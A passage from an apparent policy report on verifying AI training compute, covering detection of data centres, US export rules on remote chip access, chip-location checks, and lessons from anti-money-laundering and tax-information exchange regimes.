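In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed runs of this kind had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

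Volunteer runs are much closer to a fixed reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, so one more year of growth at the same rate would bring a volunteer run to the threshold in early 2027. Past growth may not continue, but Epoch AI thinks there is room for it. It calculates that a network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project for medical research, could reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

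Monitoring such a run site by site would require very low thresholds. Eight B200s have about the computing power of 20 H100s, which just exceeds the 16-H100 threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty but is far below Aguirre's. Epoch AI concludes that where enforcement relies on large data centres, these projects limit the size of model that regulation can affect.

### What outsiders can find without cooperation

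If nobody shares records, other governments can still look for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easily outsiders could tell an AI data centre from an ordinary building as the data centre gets smaller. The main clue is the data centre's cooling equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building this small: only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, and this one needs about 2,000 m² |
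| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers beside what may be a single 12-metre container | Similar units serve 43% of US commercial buildings |

This is why they put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. The number of candidates also rises steeply below that. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, which doesn't include the ordinary buildings that look similar.

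The 10 MW figure rests on one open study of an automated classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, but those were only 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the evidence for a sharp drop in detection at 10 MW is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say that the study does not establish the smallest size anyone could detect. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that open research does not describe.

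Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. The range matters for a treaty because 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Production figures set a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after the rest are traced to known owners.

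Other methods need more cooperation. Aircraft can take closer pictures, but a government can refuse them its airspace. Electricity companies can detect a steady load of 10 MW, but others can learn of it only if the companies are willing to share their records. In the United States, however, 137 cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady loads, as do many factories and large hospitals. Ansari found no published study of how often a search based on power use would raise a false alarm.

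Each third of the Indian laboratory's job would need about 3.3 MW, close to the largest site that the classifier missed. If the laboratory owned three sites of that size, satellites might well miss all of them. Because it rents, its chips are more likely to be in larger buildings alongside many other customers' machines. Satellites can see those buildings, but a photograph of one would not show that the laboratory was using it.

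### What a provider can tell from part of a job

A provider is better placed than a satellite to recognise AI jobs. Researchers have reported software that does this with 95% accuracy, but that figure comes from cooperative settings. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to mislead it. Ansari also says that accuracy falls when a run spans several providers, but doesn't say by how much.

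Splitting a job among more providers lowers the chance that all of them will recognise their part as training. If each of three providers has a 95% chance of recognising its part, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three do so is 86%. For 20 providers it is 36%. The real figures would probably be lower, because smaller parts look more like ordinary work.

Recognising training does not reveal its scale either, because many customers train small models. A provider that hosted one Covenant-72B contributor could correctly classify the work on its eight chips as training without knowing that it was part of a run to build a 72-billion-parameter model. Outgoing data offers a clue, since separate parts of one run have to exchange updates. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the volume of this traffic and the internet addresses at the other end could expose a divided job, but they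 expect this to be difficult unless providers share their observations. DiLoCo and similar methods also leave much less traffic to detect.

Some parts of training look like running a finished model for users. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt a large number of problems and rewarding the better answers, and generating those answers is the same kind of work as answering users. In INTELLECT-2, a project that used this method with more than 800 contributing machines, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI. A provider that hosted only answer-generating machines would probably conclude that its customer was running a chatbot.

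Secure counters built into the chips could one day replace some of this guesswork by giving each provider a more reliable figure for the amount of computing in its third of the laboratory's job. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia did not design the counters to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Matching the three providers' figures would still depend on the customer and ownership records.

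## Can the United States impose the checks alone through its control of chips?

Agreement would matter less if one government could impose the checks on operators everywhere. The United States comes closest to that power. American companies design most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, and US export rules still apply to a chip after it has left the country. An Indonesian company may need an American licence to pass an Nvidia chip on to a buyer abroad, or even to another company in Indonesia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the official phrase for this, "The law follows the goods". The US government can fine a foreign company that breaks the rules, and can prosecute its managers if another country extradites them. It can also stop the company from getting more chips, which is probably the penalty operators fear most.

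Conditions on chips can therefore apply to companies that the 2024 customer-identification proposal could not cover, such as the Dutch provider in Johor. That provider needs Nvidia chips, and the US government can decide what it must do to get them.

### From approved data centres to an unregulated rental market

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export rules, first sought these checks through an exchange. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) describes a programme in which data centres abroad could apply for prior approval to get advanced chips more quickly. In return, the operator might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers and security, and the host country's government had to give assurances about the technology.

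In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes two kinds of approval for data-centre operators. Universal approval limited how an operator could spread its computing power among countries, while national approval came with a cap on chips for each country. Small buyers were mostly exempt. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a customer could get 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

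The AI Diffusion Rule's breadth would have been useful for monitoring, because it gave BIS a say over large AI data centres in most countries, whether their customers were Chinese, Indian or French. American chip makers objected to that breadth, and their trade body, SIA (2025), complained that the quotas covered mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how small the cluster was. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed relations with other countries.

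BIS published three pieces of guidance at the same time. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US rules, because BIS presumed that somebody had made or exported them without a required licence. Another listed warning signs for chip sellers. The third concerned cloud providers that train models for companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Sellers were to treat such training as a sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use, and a foreign provider that supported such uses could end up on the US export blacklist.

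This left ordinary commercial rental largely alone, so Chinese companies could apparently go on renting chips abroad, as INF Tech did in Jakarta.

Congress considered closing the gap by law. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would have given BIS power to restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services, but it did not become law. In the same month, BIS eased its policy on sales to China. It began to consider some licences for advanced chips case by case, after three years of presuming it would refuse them. In November, BIS acted on rentals without waiting for Congress.

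### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it is in force even though the agency is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. A company counts as *restricted* here if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

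BIS adds up the capacity of *linked data centres*, separate sites that share work and data as a single whole, even if the link is only digital. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the requirement also extends to a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. If the Indian laboratory in Johor were training its model for a firm in Shanghai, its rental would count.

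As in the 2024 proposal, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. To show that it did not know, a supplier must get information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted place directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

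This presumption could spread customer checks quickly. In the Johor chain, Nvidia or a server maker now has a reason to ask the Dutch provider who is behind the American reseller, and the Dutch provider has a reason to pass the question on. But the presumption also covers operators that are "unable" to answer, so a provider might lose its chips because European or Chinese law forbids it to disclose its customers' details.

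The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence, and whoever runs or owns the machines must apply. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. Operators that already served such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS decides these applications case by case.

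A second provision requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that they will end up with prohibited users. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. BIS's summary names only the other five countries, and earlier rules already required licences for most of the Middle East, so less may have changed for the UAE.

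The two provisions have several exceptions and gaps:

| What escapes | From which requirement | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop | Data-centre licence | The supplier reports the arrangement to BIS |
| Chips for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in the United States | Licence for the five countries | The supplier sends BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, further users, and the type and number of chips |
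| Data centres inside the United States | Both | None, because nobody has exported the chips |
| Shipments already on their way on 19 November | Both | They arrive within 30 days |

An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Johor without a licence, while its Dutch competitor needs one. But the data-centre provision has no such exception, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the American company needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP in Johor to restricted companies.

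### What 758 chips can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is easy to convert into chips and training time. As before, each chip works at 40% of its 16-bit peak:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP per chip ≈ 758 chips

758 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 382 days

These chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would draw less than 1 MW, whereas the May 2025 guidance had directed sellers' attention to data centres above 10 MW. Crossing the threshold takes 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which fit in four racks.

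The threshold is thus far too low to single out the training of leading models. It also measures how much capacity a customer can use at one time, with no regard to how long the job lasts or whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. The effect is clearest when the main provision meets different customers:

| Customer and site | Aggregate TPP | Does serving it require a data-centre licence? |
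| --- | --- | --- |
| INF Tech, on 32 racks of Blackwell chips in Jakarta | 83 million | Yes |
| A Chinese company running a finished chatbot on 800 H100s in Johor | 12.7 million | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop ranking its products on 5,000 H100s in Singapore | 79 million | No, if the supplier reports it |
| The Indian laboratory, training its own model on 10,000 H100s in Johor | 158 million | No, unless it trains or supplies models for a restricted company |
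| An American developer, training on 100,000 H100s in Norway | 1.6 billion | No, on the same condition |
| A Chinese company training on 5,000 H100s in Texas | 79 million | No |

A safety regulator would care most about the American developer, whose run is by far the largest, and little about the chatbot. BIS instead wants to stop companies from rival countries from renting chips that it will not let them freely buy. It mentions weapons development and cyber-espionage as uses it wants to prevent. The low threshold suits that purpose, partly because it makes jobs harder to split. To match the laboratory's 10,000 H100s with at most 757 in each place, a Chinese developer would need at least 14 data centres that did not count as linked. It would also lose some efficiency, and suppliers might still notice.

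The low threshold seems to apply to the combined capacity of all restricted companies at a data centre, so eight Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed it. Operators would then have to establish who owns their small customers as well as their large ones, which would bring back the cost per account that trade bodies complained of in 2024.

### Is renting out a chip an export?

BIS may have lacked the authority to write all of the rule. It had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale, which quotes this advice, adds that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

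BIS now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It can argue that it is licensing shipments of chips, as it always has, and only asking what the buyer will do with them. That argument looks fairly strong for new chips, which cross a border, but weaker for chips already in a data centre. When an operator in Johor takes on a Chinese customer, BIS has to call this a transfer, even though the chips stay in the same rack and keep the same owner. WilmerHale also notes that the rule never identifies the prohibition that would make existing operators need their 90-day licences.

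Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS also claims that this rule always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, and says that companies that read the rule more narrowly should report themselves. Under this interpretation, the sale to Indosat may have been illegal if INF Tech was using most of the computing power at the Jakarta site, although lawyers had told the Wall Street Journal that the deal complied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier deals "contestable".

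BIS published the rule but may not have wanted it. Its announcement said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026), which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Foreign operators may gain little from winning a legal challenge over chips they already have, because BIS can still refuse licences for future deliveries, and AI chips age fast enough that most operators will soon want new ones.

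### How host countries and companies have responded

Malaysia had been tightening its own rules since July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require permits for movements of American AI chips. Wong reports in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that the permits covered chips entering or leaving the country, and quotes an analyst who thought the ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of US export controls. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) mentions only exports, transshipments and transits, so it is unclear how far the permit requirement applied to chips that stayed in Malaysia.

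In November 2026, about a week before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could help Malaysia find smuggled chips. A company that has imported 10,000 H100s should draw roughly 10 MW when they are busy, so if it draws only 3 MW, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. The comparison would not show who rents the chips that are still there.

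BIS still put Malaysia on its list of five countries. Malaysia can improve its position, because BIS considers a country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when it decides on licences, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion also face penalties, including import restrictions, stricter export rules and blacklisting of the companies involved. Few host governments could ignore this pressure. The Business Times reported that Indonesia's government was assessing how the new controls would affect investment in data centres.

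Operators have to decide whether keeping their restricted customers justifies the extra work, and a small provider with a few Chinese customers may drop them. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. They also suggest that companies use the comment period to challenge the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. Chip makers face a duty to ask about their customers' customers. However, the rule is much narrower than the quotas SIA fought in 2025, and most countries outside the named groups no longer face a general licence requirement.

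The rule threatens the main lawful way for Chinese companies to use the best American chips. Li (2026) wrote in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the bill the House passed in January already put their plans for computing abroad at risk. They can still apply for a licence or rent chips in the United States. American authorities can at least demand records from data centres there, though allowing such rentals seems at odds with a policy meant to deny Chinese companies computing power.

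### Checking chips from a distance

A licence condition is useful only to the extent that someone can check compliance. The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has made this a public issue. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the new rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch connects that scandal with Megaspeed. Most of what has become public about Megaspeed's missing chips is still allegation.

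Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten methods of checking that somebody could put into practice within about a year, and rated how well each would work. Seven of them show the range:

| Method | What it could establish about chips in Johor | Rated effectiveness | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Whether the delivered chips are there | High | Invasive |
| Request to return certain chips at short notice | Whether the owner still has them | High | Relatively invasive |
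| Measuring how fast a chip answers | Roughly where a running chip is | High | Not invasive |
| Thorough customer checks | Who owns the buyer | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of those checks | Whether the exporter carried them out properly | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of the computing a cloud provider supplies | How much capacity each customer got | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's known business | Whether the declaration is plausible | Low | Not invasive |

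The third method estimates a chip's distance from the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have produced. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer 5 milliseconds after sending the message, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 km away and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, since congestion or a detour could also explain it. The method does not require a visit to the chip, but it does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

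All three methods with a high rating locate chips. They could have helped with Megaspeed, and they would help BIS enforce the licences for the five countries. They are nearly useless for enforcing the rule on rentals, because a chip that serves a Chinese customer from Johor is at the location listed in its papers. To enforce that rule, BIS needs to know who uses the chips, and no method for this has more than a medium rating. Ownership checks before a sale cannot detect a customer who starts renting the chips a year later. An audit of computing supplied could detect one, but nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls.

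Even the simple methods can fail. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people who receive them and test whether the machines run.

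Inspectors also need a list of the chips they should find. BIS has records of what suppliers shipped over the years, but ordinary exporters do not have to keep an inventory of what is on site now. Approved data centres had to keep one, and reported to BIS every six months. BIS is taking on a task that needs more records, but the November rule abolished the programme for approved data centres, which was one of its better sources.

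BIS is also short of money and staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to close the gap. They would rely mainly on exporters and BIS-approved private auditors, although no system for approving auditors exists yet. They acknowledge that tracking chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires company records and perhaps visits abroad. The US government can impose the duty alone, but it will often need the host country's help to check whether an operator is complying.

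### The effect on a later agreement

Control of chips solves one problem that national rules on providers cannot. In the earlier example with three providers, A and B lost customers to C because C's country required no checks. If C also depends on American chips, it has to run checks too, at least for restricted customers. This works without a treaty binding C or its government, and C has an immediate incentive to comply.

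The resulting checks could make a broader agreement easier to implement. Operators that have learned to trace ownership for BIS could use the same staff and software to report large customers of any nationality. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls could be used to test verification methods that international AI agreements might later need. This is plausible for location checks and inventories, which would be much the same under a treaty, but less plausible for customer checks that are mainly meant to identify Chinese customers.

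Other governments get little from the present arrangement. Licence applications and monthly reports go to BIS, and the rule gives neither Malaysia nor India a right to see them. If the Indian laboratory trained a dangerous model in Johor, the Malaysian government would not learn of it through the rule, and the US government might not either. A host country also bears the cost of enforcement and may lose investment. The exemption for American buyers adds to the suspicion that the rule favours American cloud companies.

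American leverage also depends on operators having nowhere else to buy chips. The May 2025 warning against Huawei's chips was partly meant to preserve this, as are provisions in the new rule that make it harder for designers from China and some other countries to have advanced chips made by foreign factories. Neither measure can stop Chinese factories from making chips for Chinese designers. If those chips become good and plentiful enough, a data centre that uses only them will not need a BIS licence for its next delivery, though its operator may still fear American penalties. Strict conditions give host countries a reason to encourage such alternatives, so the US government may weaken its leverage by using it. Nobody knows how fast this will happen, but a monitoring scheme meant to last decades should not depend on one country controlling the chip supply throughout.

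After the United States, China is the country whose participation a safety agreement would need most, and the rule probably makes that participation harder to get. A customer form that asks about beneficial owners will look like export enforcement to Chinese officials, whatever the treaty calls it. They could also doubt how long any American promise would last. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States first required licences for most of the world, then left a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips, and then issued a rule treating some of those rentals as having been violations all along.

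Host countries that have to collect ownership records for Washington anyway may instead prefer a shared system that sends them records in return. A US tax law that first put duties on foreign banks led to such a system for tax. The same could happen with compute if the US government were willing to share what it learns and to accept reports on American customers too, but the November rule doesn't commit it to either.

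## How did customer checks and shared reporting spread through banking and tax?

Banks in most countries must identify their customers, report suspicious payments to their government and tell the tax authorities about accounts held by foreigners. In 1989 few countries required any of this. The duties spread from a small group of rich countries over the next thirty years, and people who want similar checks on compute providers often cite them as a model. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft called for a know-your-customer programme for advanced AI in 2023. The following year, it opposed the US government's version.

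### From 16 members to 205 jurisdictions

In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich economies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to keep drug traffickers from hiding their profits in banks. They intended it to be temporary, according to the editorial *When the FATF comes calling* (2024). Its original 16 members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, including Switzerland and Australia. Within a year they had agreed on 40 Recommendations, which set out the laws and powers a country needs to detect and punish money laundering. The Recommendations are not a treaty. Each government writes them into its own law, which banks must follow.

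FATF's own history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), describes how the organisation checked that members did this. From 1991 it monitored them, and it soon added *mutual evaluations*, in which experts from other countries examine a member's laws and practice and all the members discuss the findings. From 1993, nine regional bodies took on the same standards and evaluations for countries outside the core group. By 2019 FATF had 38 members and its network covered 205 jurisdictions, most of which had no part in writing the original rules.

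Many countries joined because staying out had become expensive. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began to publish the names of jurisdictions with weak rules. It cannot fine a country, but banks elsewhere respond to the list by asking more questions about payments from listed countries, charging more for them or no longer handling them. All 23 jurisdictions on the early lists had changed their rules by 2007. Under the system that followed, FATF can open a review if, for example, a country does badly on 20 of its 40 Recommendations. By February 2019 it had reviewed 81 countries and publicly named 69, of which 44 had made the required reforms and come off the list. Israel and Russia were both on the first list in 2000 and later became members, though FATF suspended Russia in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine.

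These figures come from FATF itself and count reforms rather than any fall in money laundering, but they still show that outside pressure can change laws in dozens of countries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) scored the financial-secrecy rules of 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015 and found that standards rose, although many people in the 1990s had expected competition for mobile capital to push them down everywhere. By 2015 even the worst-scoring countries had stricter rules on paper than most of the best-scoring countries had in 1990.

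Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports from other banks rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums into smaller ones, and Congress later made this a crime. The checks are also expensive. One estimate that Egan and Heim cite puts financial firms' spending on them at $274 billion worldwide in 2022.

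### How a report crosses a border

When a bank suspects a customer, it files a report with its country's *financial intelligence unit*, an agency that analyses such reports and passes the promising ones to the police. The units exchange information through the Egmont Group, a network founded in 1995 that had 166 member units by 2023.

Units in the Egmont Group share information directly with each other, not through a common pool of reports. If Malaysia's unit has doubts about the Dubai firm in the Johor example, it sends a question over the group's secure network to the unit in the United Arab Emirates. That unit answers as far as its own law allows and can limit how Malaysia uses the answer. Malaysia needs the Emirati unit's permission before giving the information to anyone else. A unit can also send a tip without being asked.

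Governments probably accept this system because each keeps control of its own records. A similar network for compute would avoid an international customer database, which many governments would oppose. But it would do little to detect the Indian laboratory's job when it is split among three providers under three names, because none of the three governments would have a reason to ask the others about it.

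Governments have become better at exchanging records than at ensuring the records name the right person. By April 2019, FATF's network had assessed 75 countries under its current method, and 42 of them achieved good results on international cooperation. Countries did worse at preventing the misuse of companies to hide an owner, with 44% receiving the lowest rating, 46% the next lowest, and none the highest.

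### 7,466 requests for an anonymous company

A company with no real business, known as a *shell company*, can hold a bank account or rent chips while hiding the person who controls it. FATF's standards require that authorities be able to find that person. In practice, this depends on the firms that set up companies for clients, because they are often the only ones able to ask for a passport.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether these firms ask customers for proof of identity. Around 2011 they posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed 7,466 requests to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. They assigned different versions of the email at random, so that any difference in the answers would be due to the wording. They counted a firm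 as fully compliant if it required a certified copy of an official photo ID.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. One firm told a customer whose profile suggested terrorist financing that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25". The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich countries before one offered a company with no identity check. Among American firms that replied, 41.5% required no documents, compared with 16.5% in the mainly foreign sample.

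This table gives the share of *all* requests, including those that got no answer, that led to an offer with no identity check:

| What the email added | International sample | US sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing suspicious | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| A mention of FATF's identification rule | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| A mention of penalties (from the US tax authority in the American sample) | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 10.1% |
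| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| An offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | Not tried |

Telling firms about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of it was probably not the main problem. Mentioning the US tax authority reduced the share of American firms offering anonymity, but mentioning FATF penalties had no statistically significant effect on firms elsewhere. When customers offered extra money, the share of firms demanding certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a later peer-reviewed analysis, found that firms in tax havens did respond when an email invoked international law.

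About half of the international requests and more than three-quarters of the American ones got no reply. To test whether silence was a polite way of refusing suspicious customers, the researchers wrote again to firms that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that message too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests and found no improvement (Findley, Gullo and colleagues). The share of requests that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the decline may not be real. But governments had introduced many new ownership laws during the decade, and compliance should have visibly improved if those laws worked. Several countries had opened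 public registers of beneficial owners but did not check the entries, and the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

The same researchers compared countries' laws in 2010 with the results of the first round. Stricter laws went with better behaviour, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries. The tax havens did well on both counts, probably because FATF's leading members had put them under so much pressure, and nobody could put similar pressure on the United States.

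FATF's own president was just as critical in 2021, saying that most banks and companies "take a basic tick-box approach", as quoted by Findley, Gullo and colleagues. FATF says its new round of evaluations will look harder at whether countries' measures work. Its regional bodies were due to adopt their first reports under that round by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Treaties that moved the money

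Tax authorities also wanted information from foreign banks, so that they could tax the income their residents earned on accounts abroad. French banks report their customers' investment income to the French tax office, but for most of the last century Swiss banks with French customers did not. In April 2009 the G20, a group of major economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Within five days every haven had agreed, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties.

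The treaties were weak because they required a bank's government to answer a request only if it named a taxpayer and was backed by a documented suspicion. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, point out that the United States made 894 requests from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 treaties, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

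To find out what the treaties did, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures on who held deposits where. For 13 havens, the data gave the deposits of each country's residents every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. Their basic equation was:

log(deposits of country *i* in haven *j*) = constant + *β* × (1 if *i* and *j* have a treaty, otherwise 0) + an effect for the pair of countries + an effect for the quarter

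The last two effects remove anything permanent about a pair, such as a shared language, and anything that hit all havens at once, such as the financial crisis. *β* is then the change that came with a treaty. It was −0.116, so deposits fell by about 11%. Some of this money belongs to companies that weren't evading tax. If tax evaders owned half of it, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%.

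Very little of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, and the havens that cooperated least gained business from the crackdown. When France signed a treaty with one haven, French deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven without a French treaty, but did not rise in havens that already had one. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two effective treaties, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

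The target of 12 treaties made this easier. Almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. These treaties counted towards the target but were useless to France or Germany. Covering every haven's dealings with every country would have taken about 11,000 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that one agreement covering everybody would work better than signing countries up one by one.

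The study covers bank deposits but not shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland. Shell companies also obscure who owns the deposits, since nearly a quarter of haven deposits belonged on paper to owners in other havens. The study tested only the exchange of records on request. Governments have since moved to sending records automatically, and the study cannot show how well that works.

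### From an American threat to a common standard

The US Congress had lost patience with requests, and in March 2010 it passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report the accounts every year. If a bank refuses, payers withhold 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States, such as interest and dividends, for the US tax authority. Few international banks could do without American investments, so nearly all complied.

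At first, privacy laws barred many foreign banks from sending customer records to the US tax authority. The United States solved this with agreements between governments. Under the most common type, a French bank, for example, reports its American customers to the French tax authority, which forwards the records to the United States. This removed the conflict of laws and let France ask in return for records of French residents' accounts in the United States.

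Once banks had built systems to find one country's taxpayers, finding other countries' taxpayers cost much less. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard at the G20's request. Under the standard, a bank asks each customer where they pay tax and checks the answer against the records it already keeps under anti-laundering rules. Once a year it reports the balances and income of foreign residents to its own tax authority, which sends the data to the countries where they live. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank also reports the people who control it. Banks report this information whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including China.

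The United States stayed out. Its official position is that it already exchanges information under its FATCA agreements, but it sends much less than it receives. Under many of those agreements, it promises partners some data on interest and dividends, but not account balances or the names of people behind companies. To send more, it would need Congress to make American banks report more, but Congress did not act when the Obama administration asked. Banks with many foreign depositors opposed the change. The United States also had little to gain from joining, since its own law already brought in the records it wanted. A French tax evader can therefore still hold money in an American bank through a company without France automatically receiving the bank's records.

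### How far the precedent fits compute

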